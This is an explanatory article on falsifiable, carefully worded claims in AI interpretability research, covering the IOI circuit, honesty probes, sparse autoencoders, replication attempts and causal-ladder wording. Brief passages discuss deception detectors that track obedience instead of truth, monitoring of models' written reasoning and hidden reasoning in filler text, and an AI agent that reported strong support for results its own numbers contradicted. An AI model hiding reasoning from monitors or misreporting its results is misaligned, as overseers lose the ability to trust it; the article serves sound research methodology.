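# Falsification-First Reporting Standards for Claims About AI Model Internals

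## What claims about a model's internals say, and what it takes to refute one

To learn how a trained AI model produces its outputs, interpretability researchers examine the values it computes along the way. Their results are mostly claims about model internals, which are statements that some part of a trained network represents, computes or causes something. One such claim is that a few components of a language model copy names from earlier in a sentence. Another is that a direction among the model's internal values encodes honesty. Safety researchers hope to use claims like the second to catch models that deceive their users, so a false one could do harm. In falsification-first reporting, the researcher states before the deciding experiment which result would show the claim to be wrong.

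### Activations, layers and heads

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The values it computes for a particular input are its activations. They change with every prompt, unlike the weights, which stay the same after training.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head working at the last word can put most of its weight on a name ten words earlier ("attend" to it) and copy something about the name forward. The MLP then transforms the information at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later components use as input. The model converts the final sum into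 a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. "Head 9.6" is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

### What the methods measure

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Its accuracy measures how well the property can be recovered from them, not whether the model uses that information. Accuracy can mislead even as a measure of recoverability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?*, their history of the field, that many badly controlled probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

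Ablation removes or overwrites a component's output, and the change in behaviour measures how much the behaviour depends on that component. The researcher has to choose a replacement value. Many researchers use the component's average output over other prompts rather than zero, because later components may rely on the usual average value.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into a second run and measures how far this change alone shifts the second run's output towards the first run's answer.

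A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. It measures which recurring patterns are enough to rebuild the activations. People then label the features, and a label that fits one kind of text may not fit another. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers had found using chat-formatted text and that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

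A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when run on its own.

### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

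The model's score was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 examples the difference averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e to the power 3.56). The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of examples. The task is still used as a test bed, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for GPT-2 small. The two percentages probably differ because of scoring and prompts. "Mary" can have a higher logit than "John" and still have a lower one than some third word.

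Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Using path patching, their refinement of activation patching, they replaced what one head sends directly to a chosen destination with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. After finding the heads that write the answer, they looked for the heads that influence those, and repeated the search for earlier heads. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

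| Class | Heads | Role that Wang and colleagues assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the Name Movers' attention away from "John" (S is the subject) |
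| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the Name Movers are gone |

Some of these roles have direct support. When Wang and colleagues fed names through the Name Movers' weights, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they patched in the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from sentences in which Mary and John had swapped roles, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now led "Mary" by about as much as "Mary" had led before. Other roles have weaker support. Wang and colleagues found the eight Backup Name Movers only because knocking out all three Name Movers reduced the logit difference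 by just 5%, and they describe their selection of those eight as arbitrary. They also skipped checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction heads for lack of time. Later work, including *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), has found that circuit claims can change with the analyst's defensible choices.

### Falsification and severe tests

The demand that a claim be open to refutation goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that he was struck by the contrast between Einstein's theory of relativity and the psychoanalysis of Freud and Adler. Relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies. This was improbable given the physics of the day, and Eddington's 1919 observations would have refuted the theory if they had shown otherwise. Psychoanalysis could explain any human behaviour, which Popper considered a weakness. He held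 that favourable evidence, which is easy to collect for almost any theory, counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, for which "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, turned this into a standard for judging evidence. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that a claim has passed a severe test if it survived a procedure that would probably have exposed any flaws. If the procedure would almost certainly have agreed with the claim even if it were false, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test". One of her examples is a model from Duke University for choosing cancer treatments. Its developers removed more than half of the patient samples, kept those that fitted best, and checked the model against them. Researchers elsewhere kept their test data separate and found that the model predicted no better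 than chance.

The IOI circuit shows how much tests of a single claim can differ in severity. The claim is that 26 heads are the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues ran the circuit on its own, with everything outside it averaged away, it came within 0.46 of the model's logit difference of 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. But a smaller circuit, with about half as many heads and no Backup or Negative Name Movers, came within 0.1. A circuit can therefore pass the faithfulness test while leaving out parts the model uses, so passing is weak evidence that the 26 heads are the whole mechanism.

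A harsher test checked whether the circuit was complete. If it contains everything that matters, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should hurt both similarly. Random removals produced small gaps between the two, but a search for the worst removals found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the entire effect. Wang and colleagues reported that the completeness claim failed, and this failure is more informative than the 87% figure.

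Wang and colleagues also drew a risky prediction from the circuit. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" inserted, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead produced an error rate of only 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates, but weaker evidence for the particular heads because, as they concede, someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

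In logic, one black swan disproves "all swans are white", but Popper accepted that in practice a single contrary observation rarely settles a scientific question, because the observation may be wrong. If ablating an attention head changes nothing, the head might be idle, another component might have taken over its role, or the code might have a bug. To count the result as evidence against a claim that the head matters, a researcher needs controls that rule out the last two explanations.

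### "This feature represents honesty"

*Representation Engineering* (2023), which treats concepts as patterns across a model's activations, uses honesty as its in-depth example. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on honest and dishonest answers, finds that it separates them well, and reports that "this feature represents honesty". The model then plays a conspiracy theorist and writes that the Moon landing was filmed on a set. If the probe flags the sentence, the researcher can say that it detected a falsehood. If the probe doesn't flag it, the researcher can say that the model was sincere within its role. Neither result can refute the claim, which was Popper's complaint about psychoanalysis.

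The word "represents" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the activations vary with honesty, or that the model uses them to determine what it writes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers also lack test cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, took out some of the slack by definition. A model's default belief is the answer it gives consistently, over five samples, as a plain helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. Anything that contradicts this answer counts as a lie, whatever part the model is playing. One can dispute the definition, since an actor reciting lines is not lying in the everyday sense, but it fixes what the probe has to detect.

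They then built test sets that pull truth apart from things that usually accompany it. In one, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting instruction, and the incorrect one as "[11]", which obeys it. With such pairs the claim about honesty can become a prediction:

> Each test pair contains a correct answer that breaks a formatting instruction and an incorrect answer that obeys it. In Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe whose weights and layer are fixed beforehand will score the correct answer as more truthful in at least 90% of these pairs. A lower figure refutes the claim.

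The 90% figure is illustrative, and a researcher would have to defend it. The prediction is risky because the rival explanations now imply different scores. A probe that tracks truth should score near 100%, one that tracks nothing relevant near 50%, and one that tracks obedience near zero.

Von Klinski and colleagues ran eight published probes on this formatting test and two others, one in which the context made false answers more likely than true ones and one in which the model's persona privately held a false belief. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. Their own new probe passed all three, so the standard is achievable, although its training data included answers that conflict with instructions, which made the formatting test easier for it than for the others.

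As a control, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applied its probes to inserted responses that stated no answer, so the responses could not differ in whether they contained a lie. The probes still distinguished between the instructions the model had received, which means a probe can score well as a lie detector on text that contains no lies.

### Reproducing and replicating, exploring and confirming

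Reproducing a result means obtaining it again from the same code, data and model. Replicating it means testing the same claim with a new implementation, new data or another model. Someone who reruns the released IOI code on GPT-2 small and gets 3.56 has reproduced a number, which shows that it was honestly obtained, but little more. Wang and colleagues took a first step towards replicating their own result by examining the larger GPT-2 medium. A small set of heads also wrote directly to the output in that model, but not all of them attended to the two names as the Name Movers do. Some authors use these terms differently. Lee and colleagues call an interpretation "reproducible" when it still holds on inputs unlike the original ones, which is replication by the definitions above.

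A wrong result can replicate if the study design never tested why the claim might be wrong, as Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Means to valuable exploration*. For example, a probe that tracks obedience will look like an honesty detector in every laboratory that trains and tests it on data where the honest answers are also the obedient ones.

Höfler and colleagues, who write about psychology, also separate exploratory from confirmatory work. Exploratory work searches data freely for new hypotheses, while confirmatory work tests a stated hypothesis against a threshold that the data cannot influence. Both are necessary, but presenting exploratory findings as confirmatory does harm. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. If none of them were involved in some behaviour, and a researcher tested each at the customary 5% level, about seven would pass by chance. Reporting those seven as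 confirmed would be an error, but reporting them as candidates to test on fresh prompts would be good exploration. Most of the IOI work was exploratory in this sense, because the researchers found heads, looked at what they did, and named them.

### The call for falsifiable interpretability

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos brought the argument explicitly to interpretability, criticizing the field for relying on intuition and attractive pictures. One of their examples was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after researchers scrambled the network's weights, so the maps could hardly be explaining what the network had learned. Another example was the practice of explaining networks through single neurons. A neuron in one language model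 had become known for responding to sentiment, yet ablating it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment.

Leavitt and Morcos showed how to make a vague hypothesis testable by rewriting one in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network) cannot be refuted, because nobody can say what would count as evidence against "foundation". A prediction that such neurons exist can be refuted, but confirming it would reveal little about whether the network needs them. A prediction that ablating them lowers accuracy is better. The strong version predicts that accuracy should drop on inputs containing the feature, and drop more when the ablated neuron is more selective. It also includes a rival prediction that if the network relies on patterns spread over many neurons, removing those patterns should do more damage than removing single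 neurons.

Causal methods such as ablation and patching have since brought the field closer to this standard. Lee and colleagues (2026) judge that mechanistic work now offers hypotheses "from weakly to moderately falsifiable". But they also find that intervening on one feature often disturbs several behaviours, and that different features can seem to control the same behaviour. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a researcher whose claim misses one cannot quietly replace it with a weaker claim that passes.

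Falsification-first reporting applies this discipline throughout a study. The researcher words the claim no more strongly than the planned evidence can support, chooses the baselines and controls that the result must beat, and checks whether other reasonable analyses give the same answer. Before the deciding run, the researcher writes down which result would refute the claim and registers the plan with a date that others can verify. During the work, the researcher keeps a log of what was tried and uses scripts to rebuild every published number from stored data. The published report includes failures as well as successes, and a table lists each claim with its test, scope and verdict.

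## How interpretability findings have failed when others checked them

Researchers who check one another's interpretability findings sometimes cannot run the code, or get a different number when they do. Sometimes a finding holds in one model but not in another. In one well-documented case, two teams trained the same network on the same task and published incompatible accounts of how it worked. Code that won't run only leaves a claim untested, while a failed replication can narrow or refute it.

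### Code that fails and numbers that change

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads interpretability research, runs its code and fills in a pass/fail checklist. The checklist covers coherence (whether the results support the claims and the code follows the plan), reproducibility, and generalizability to new models or data. They applied it to 30 research outputs: ten replications of established papers by AI agents, ten answers by AI agents to open-ended questions, and ten code repositories written by human researchers.

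Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. This doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were irreproducible, because failing one check was enough to count, and the checks included one for needlessly repeated code. The agent also evaluated each output three times and recorded a fail if any run produced one. On average, outputs failed 60% of the checks on whether the code ran properly and 27.3% of the checks on consistency.

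One AI agent, studying how a model predicts acronyms, reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. The full-dataset figure was higher, so the report had not inflated its result, but readers could not tell what the number measured. Another AI agent tried to replicate the indirect object identification circuit and concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, compared with the 87% faithfulness that Wang and colleagues had reported. Among the human-written repositories, one lacked the code for probe and attack experiments that its paper reported, and another contained a notebook that would not open because of a missing bracket.

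Three of the paper's authors also judged the outputs by hand with the same checklists, spending an average of 2.2 hours on each. They found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and raised 51 others, some of which came from reading the checklist differently, for instance on what counts as repeated code. Only one expert judged each output, so Bai and colleagues could not measure how often experts agree with each other. Because AI agents had produced two thirds of the sample, the failure rates reflect automated research at least as much as the published literature. The evidence that running the code matters is stronger. MechEvalAgent agreed with the human judges more than 80% of the time, while versions that could not run the code, or could not see it at all, agreed only about 45% of the time.

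### Findings that did not appear in another model

A failure in a new model refutes a claim only if the claim covered that model. For example, a failure in Llama may refute the claim that large language models can do something, but not the claim that Claude can do it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic made the fairly narrow claim that models can notice and identify injected concepts "in certain scenarios". He added the activation pattern for a concept to Claude's residual stream and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. To pass, Claude had to stay coherent, and it had to report the injection and name the concept before its own text could give the concept away. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength.

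*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports an independent researcher's repeat of the test on Meta's model. Llama never passed in 400 trials, and it raised no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. Its answers were coherent but didn't mention the concept when the injection was weak, while strong injections made it name the concept in the middle of gibberish, such as a long run of the word "caps". Each combination of settings had 20 trials, so a combination that matched Claude's 20% pass rate would have had about a 1% chance of producing no passes (0.8 to the power 20), which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation.

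The setup is a more likely explanation for the null result. The researcher tested two concepts on a compressed version of the model, using different injection code, and nobody outside Anthropic can run that code on Claude to show that it would detect the effect. The null result therefore doesn't refute Lindsey's finding about Claude. It is evidence against the broader claim that any large model trained as an assistant can introspect in this sense. The researcher interpreted it that way too, and suspected, with low confidence, that something in Anthropic's training explains the difference.

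Other critics question whether the effect is introspection. In *Introspection or entropy?*, a researcher ran the injection experiment on 14 open-weight models (models anyone can download) and also asked them factual questions unrelated to the injected concept. The shifts towards "yes" depended on how confident the model had already been in its yes-or-no answer, which suggests that injection disturbs the output generally. When a commenter raised this explanation with the researcher who had tested Llama, the researcher liked it but pointed out that the sample included no Anthropic models. The commenter agreed that only a run on Claude would be decisive. *Introspection or confusion?* attributes the effect in small models entirely to noise, but states that its experiments have no bearing on larger ones.

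Other evidence supports the claim that models can introspect. A commenter on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which one, so that a general tendency to say "yes" could not improve its accuracy. Larger models were more accurate. Another team repeated Lindsey's test on large open models. The models often detected that something was wrong without identifying it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words like "apple". This partial replication suggests that detecting an injection and identifying it should be separate claims.

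The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, raises a similar problem of scope. It modifies the logit lens, an older tool that converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into next-token scores as though it came from the last layer. Later layers may encode information differently, so the J-lens first multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that estimates how changes at the intermediate layer affect the last one. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2026 that the J-lens reveals a small, changing set of unspoken words that the model is reasoning with, and that these are neither echoes of the input nor predictions of the next token.

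An independent tester rebuilt the J-lens for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium and compared it with the logit lens by measuring how highly each ranked the token the model was about to produce. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and the two virtually tied at the remaining layer. In the small model, the logit lens also did better at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to the J-lens's purpose. Fitting the J-lens on five times as much text made no difference. A pruned version appeared to do better than the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers, but when the tester read its output, it had produced only nine different top guesses across 60 prompts. All were filler such as commas, which score well because they are common.

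The failure on GPT-2 is real, but it is a weak test of Anthropic's claim because the logit lens is meant to predict the next token and earlier work had found it unusually good on GPT-2. Larger models have given better results. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose commentary appears in a collection on the J-lens work by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* reports that many of the key results also held up in Qwen3.6-27B, which is about 75 times the size of GPT-2 medium. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page offers fitted lenses for 36 models and notes that attempts to swap one concept for another easily overshoot in the smaller ones. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* says the lens clearly finds something significant, but warns against reading too much into after-the-fact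 analysis. The failure on GPT-2 mostly shows that users should not assume the lens works on a small model.

The result was more mixed for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic claimed that SAEs yield interpretable features in a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and that researchers can steer the model by turning those features up or down. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested both claims on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer, compared with 34 million in Anthropic's largest SAE.

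Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results. A feature labelled as mentions of coffee responded to coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed Llama's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. But a second coffee feature, in a later layer, also responded to "coffin", and suppressing it made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences responded just as readily to exposure in photography. Steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic output in early ones, and did little in late ones.

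Whether this refutes Anthropic's claim depends on how strongly one reads it. A few good examples can show that SAEs produce interpretable features, and Anthropic's team had already written that it did not consider its features completely monosemantic (responsive to a single concept). The coffin example does show that a feature's label can't be trusted without testing. However, Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so they cannot estimate how many labels are wrong. They also acknowledge that the problem may lie in the labels, which an AI model wrote, rather than in the features.

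They also found a weakness in Anthropic's evidence on steering. Anthropic had identified a safe range of steering strengths by checking that the model still did well on a general-knowledge benchmark, but a feature with no effect on the model would also pass that check.

### Two explanations of the same network

In the group-operations dispute, two peer-reviewed papers examined networks with the same design, a single hidden layer, and disagreed about what the networks had learned. The networks were so small that researchers should have been able to explain them completely. Each network receives two permutations of five items, which are ways of reordering them, and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. There are 120 such permutations, so the network has only 14,400 possible inputs.

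Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. In a branch of mathematics called representation theory, each permutation *a* gets a matrix ρ(*a*), chosen so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. On their account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) for its two inputs.
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(*ab*), the matrix of the correct answer.
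3. It scores every candidate answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹). For the correct candidate this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

They had good evidence. Traces from just two such representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits, and ablating the parts that were important under the account destroyed performance.

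Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the "matrix" is a single number, 1 or −1. They proposed that neurons sort permutations into cosets, which in the simplest case are sets of permutations that move a given item to the same position. For example, one neuron tests whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to position 5. It gives positions 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It then takes the value of the position where the first permutation puts item 1, and subtracts the value of the position from which the second permutation fills position 5. If the two positions are the same, item 1 ends up in position 5 and the result is 0. If the first permutation puts item 1 in position 2 but the second fills position 5 from position 4, the result is 2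 − (−2) = 4, which rules out every answer that puts item 1 in position 5. A mismatch can also give a negative result, but the network sets negative results to zero, so it needs partner neurons with the signs reversed to detect these cases. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of item and position, are enough to identify any permutation.

When Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. They also made the risky prediction that, if setting negative sums to zero only loses information, a network that uses the absolute value of those sums instead should do better. It did, and they argued that the matrix account gave no reason to expect this.

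Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted the coset account equally well. For the larger of the two representations, the trace equals the number of items that *ab* and *c* send to the same position, minus one. A network that counts matching positions therefore ranks the answers in the same order as one that multiplies matrices. Chughtai and colleagues had tested whether their explanation was wrong in general, but had not tested it against the coset account.

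Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that the teams led by Chughtai and Stander had both missed. In the main representation, the matrices shuffle five evenly spaced vectors just as the permutations shuffle five items. For each permutation, each neuron's input weights come from one of these vectors. The weights are therefore combinations of the representation's matrix entries, as Chughtai's team had observed, and also constant across each coset, as Stander's team had observed. Wu and colleagues also explained why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, by showing that the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one 100.

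They then turned the explanations into proofs. A good explanation should let a program guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. The program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores the others, and checks that the real network differs from the ideal one by less than that margin. Across 100 trained networks, the coset explanation never gave a guarantee above 0%. Chughtai and colleagues' account, which left the multiplication step as a black box, gave no useful guarantee either. The new explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input.

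The proof guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only the other half. They caution that a guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may give a loose bound even when the explanation is right. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' causal interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset mechanism, and the results pointed in the same direction, so the original interventions were not what Mayo calls a severe test.

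Later descriptions of the dispute are less precise. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to inconsistent methods that made the two studies incomparable, but Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the original setup. The teams disagreed because both described individual neurons correctly but inferred more than they had shown about how the neurons work together. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats the two accounts as unified, which is fair for the mathematics of single neurons but overstates how many whole networks anyone has explained. Theorists are still working on what training produces, for example in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), which covers every finite group. The original authors seem to have welcomed the challenge. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai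 for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

### Replications that succeeded

Other findings have held up. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested a method that Anthropic had introduced for tracing how a model's features influence one another. Goodfire rebuilt the method for GPT-2 small and applied it to the task of completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Other researchers had already partly explained how the model does this, so the task served as a positive control. If the method had found nothing there, its results on other tasks would be suspect too.

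The method found features that promote larger numbers, but they did not fully match the known mechanism. The neurons in the earlier work adjusted to the starting year, whereas the most influential new feature promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90. Some of the difference may be because Goodfire selected its features using a single prompt, while the earlier researchers averaged over many.

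Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety papers, ran a replication fellowship in summer 2026. It reports that Google's results on monitoring a model's written-out reasoning still hold for GPT-5.5, a considerably more capable model than those Google tested. It is also tracking whether newer models get better at using meaningless filler text to do extra hidden reasoning. The fellows often encountered incomplete code or settings that differed from the paper's. Once they have repaired the code, a rerun on a new model costs at most about $5,000, and the group plans to make such reruns routine. These examples concern what models write, which researchers can study through a company's public interface. Rerunning tests of claims about internals requires access to activations, so outsiders can do this only on open-weight models.

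### Why nobody can give a replication rate

Nobody has checked a representative sample of published interpretability claims, so the field's replication rate is unknown. Bai and colleagues selected 30 outputs to test an evaluation tool, and only ten were written by people. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, had AI systems reproduce 16 papers to grade the systems, not the papers. Second Look Research picks influential work, and individual researchers tend to pick results they find exciting or doubtful. A percentage pooled from these checks would mainly reflect how people choose what to replicate.

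Many checks are also hard to find. Lan and colleagues point out that replications and critiques are scattered across blog posts, social media threads, chat servers and private messages, some of which disappear. Nobody knows how many successful reruns went unreported because they seemed dull, or how many failed ones went unreported because the researcher suspected a bug.

Even with a complete list, people would have to agree on what counts as success. Ronge and colleagues reproduced the coffee feature but also found the coffin feature. Wu and colleagues confirmed what both earlier teams had seen in single neurons but rejected both teams' overall explanations. A result can disappear because someone changed an analytic setting, or recur every time because the method finds similar structure in random networks. Counting any of these cases as simply a success or a failure would hide which part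 of the claim had survived.

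## Wording a claim no more strongly than its evidence allows

An experiment on a model's internals produces a number under particular conditions. If a claim leaves those conditions out, nobody can tell whether a later failure counts against it. A testable claim therefore includes the quantity measured, any intervention, the model, and the data distribution (the kind of prompts used). It also includes its scope, which is how far beyond those conditions the researcher expects the result to hold.

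Someone could summarize one result about the IOI circuit as "the S-Inhibition heads tell language models which name to avoid". With the missing details supplied, it becomes:

> On template sentences with two names, GPT-2 small's average logit difference falls from 3.55 to −3.16 when the outputs of heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 are replaced with their outputs on sentences where the names have swapped roles. This result covers one model and one set of templates.

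Another researcher can rerun this and get a different number. The shorter version also implies that other language models work the same way and that the heads do this in ordinary text, but the patch tested neither. *How to Audit a Claim*, an online guide from Mechanistic Validity, treats a claim as impossible to audit unless it states or clearly implies one of five labels, such as "functional" or "transportable".

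### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough by itself to answer a question on a higher one. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability, using the example of a researcher who wants to know how a chat model comes to refuse harmful requests.

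On the first rung, association, the researcher records the activations at one layer and finds that they predict whether the model will refuse: p(refusal | activation) differs from p(refusal). This justifies saying that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might, for example, detect violent words and affect both this layer and the refusal by separate routes.

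The second rung is intervention. The researcher sets the activation to a chosen value, which Pearl writes as do(activation), and the refusal rate changes. Violent words in the prompts can't explain the change, because the prompts stayed the same. The researcher can claim that changing this activation changes the refusal rate on the tested prompts. Calling it *the* refusal mechanism would still be too strong, as would expecting the same effect on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).

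The third rung is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case. For example, after a particular jailbreak succeeds, a researcher might ask whether the model would have refused that same prompt if the activation had been different. The researcher can check a narrow claim about one prompt and one edit by running the prompt with and without the edit. This is easier than in medicine, where nobody can observe one patient both with and without a treatment.

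Joshi and colleagues also place claims of necessity and uniqueness on the third rung. These claims are harder to check because their truth depends on what else stays fixed. In the IOI circuit, for example, whether the Name Movers are necessary depends on whether the experimenter lets the backup heads take over.

The table applies this to three common methods, with invented figures.

| Method | What a result can support | What it cannot support alone |
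|---|---|---|
| Probe | "A linear probe predicts refusal from layer 12 with 95% accuracy" | "The model uses layer 12 to decide whether to refuse" |
| Activation patching | "Copying these activations from refused prompts raises the refusal rate from 10% to 60%" | "This is the refusal mechanism" |
| Ablation | "Without these heads, the refusal rate on these prompts falls from 90% to 40%" | "These heads compute refusal" or, after a null result, "these heads play no part in refusal" |

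A successful patch shows that a component is sufficient to shift the output, though other components may be able to do the same. Ablation comes closer to testing necessity, so a researcher who wants to claim that a component is both sufficient and necessary should run both experiments.

### How often the wording outruns the method

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the rung of each claim's method with the rung of its wording. They put "correlates with" on the first rung, "mediates" on the second, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the third. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded above their method's rung (95% interval 44% to 63%). Most of these were one rung too high, typically because a paper used patching and then described what a component "performs". Of all claims, 12.4% were two rungs too high, for example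 when a paper used a probe's accuracy to say what the model "encodes". The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it.

The published interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it accounts for the choice of papers but not for the choice of judge to classify the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and classified the claims under human oversight, which included checking 43 of them against the original papers. Seven language models, including Opus, then classified all the claims again. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for the method's rung but 0.56 for the claim's rung, below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of overstated claims ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% depending on the model. Opus's classifications from a fixed prompt gave 41.9%, which is outside the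 published interval.

Another objection is that "the circuit" may be only a name for the circuit that the researchers found, and that many people write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from". Joshi and colleagues accept this. When they recoded the 12 claims whose gap depended entirely on such conventions, the overall figure fell to 47.0%. Their codebook places "encodes" on the third rung, but their checklist for authors places it on the first.

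Overstated wording would matter more if it predicted failed replications. Joshi and colleagues recorded whether each finding had replicated and wrote code to compare this with the wording, but they disabled the comparison and report no result. They mention one paper with overstated wording whose findings several groups had replicated, and they warn against citing their percentage as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable.

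### The assumptions behind a causal claim

A claim on the right rung can still depend on conditions that nobody has checked. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a result to imply the causal claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching:

- The circuit includes every route that matters.
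- The patch does not switch on a route that the model normally leaves idle.
- The score captures the behaviour of interest.

Claims based on sparse autoencoders often rest on the assumption that the features are the model's own units, rather than one of many equally good ways to divide up its activations. A high score doesn't test assumptions like this one. Similarly, a patch can have a large effect because it activated a pathway the model wasn't using.

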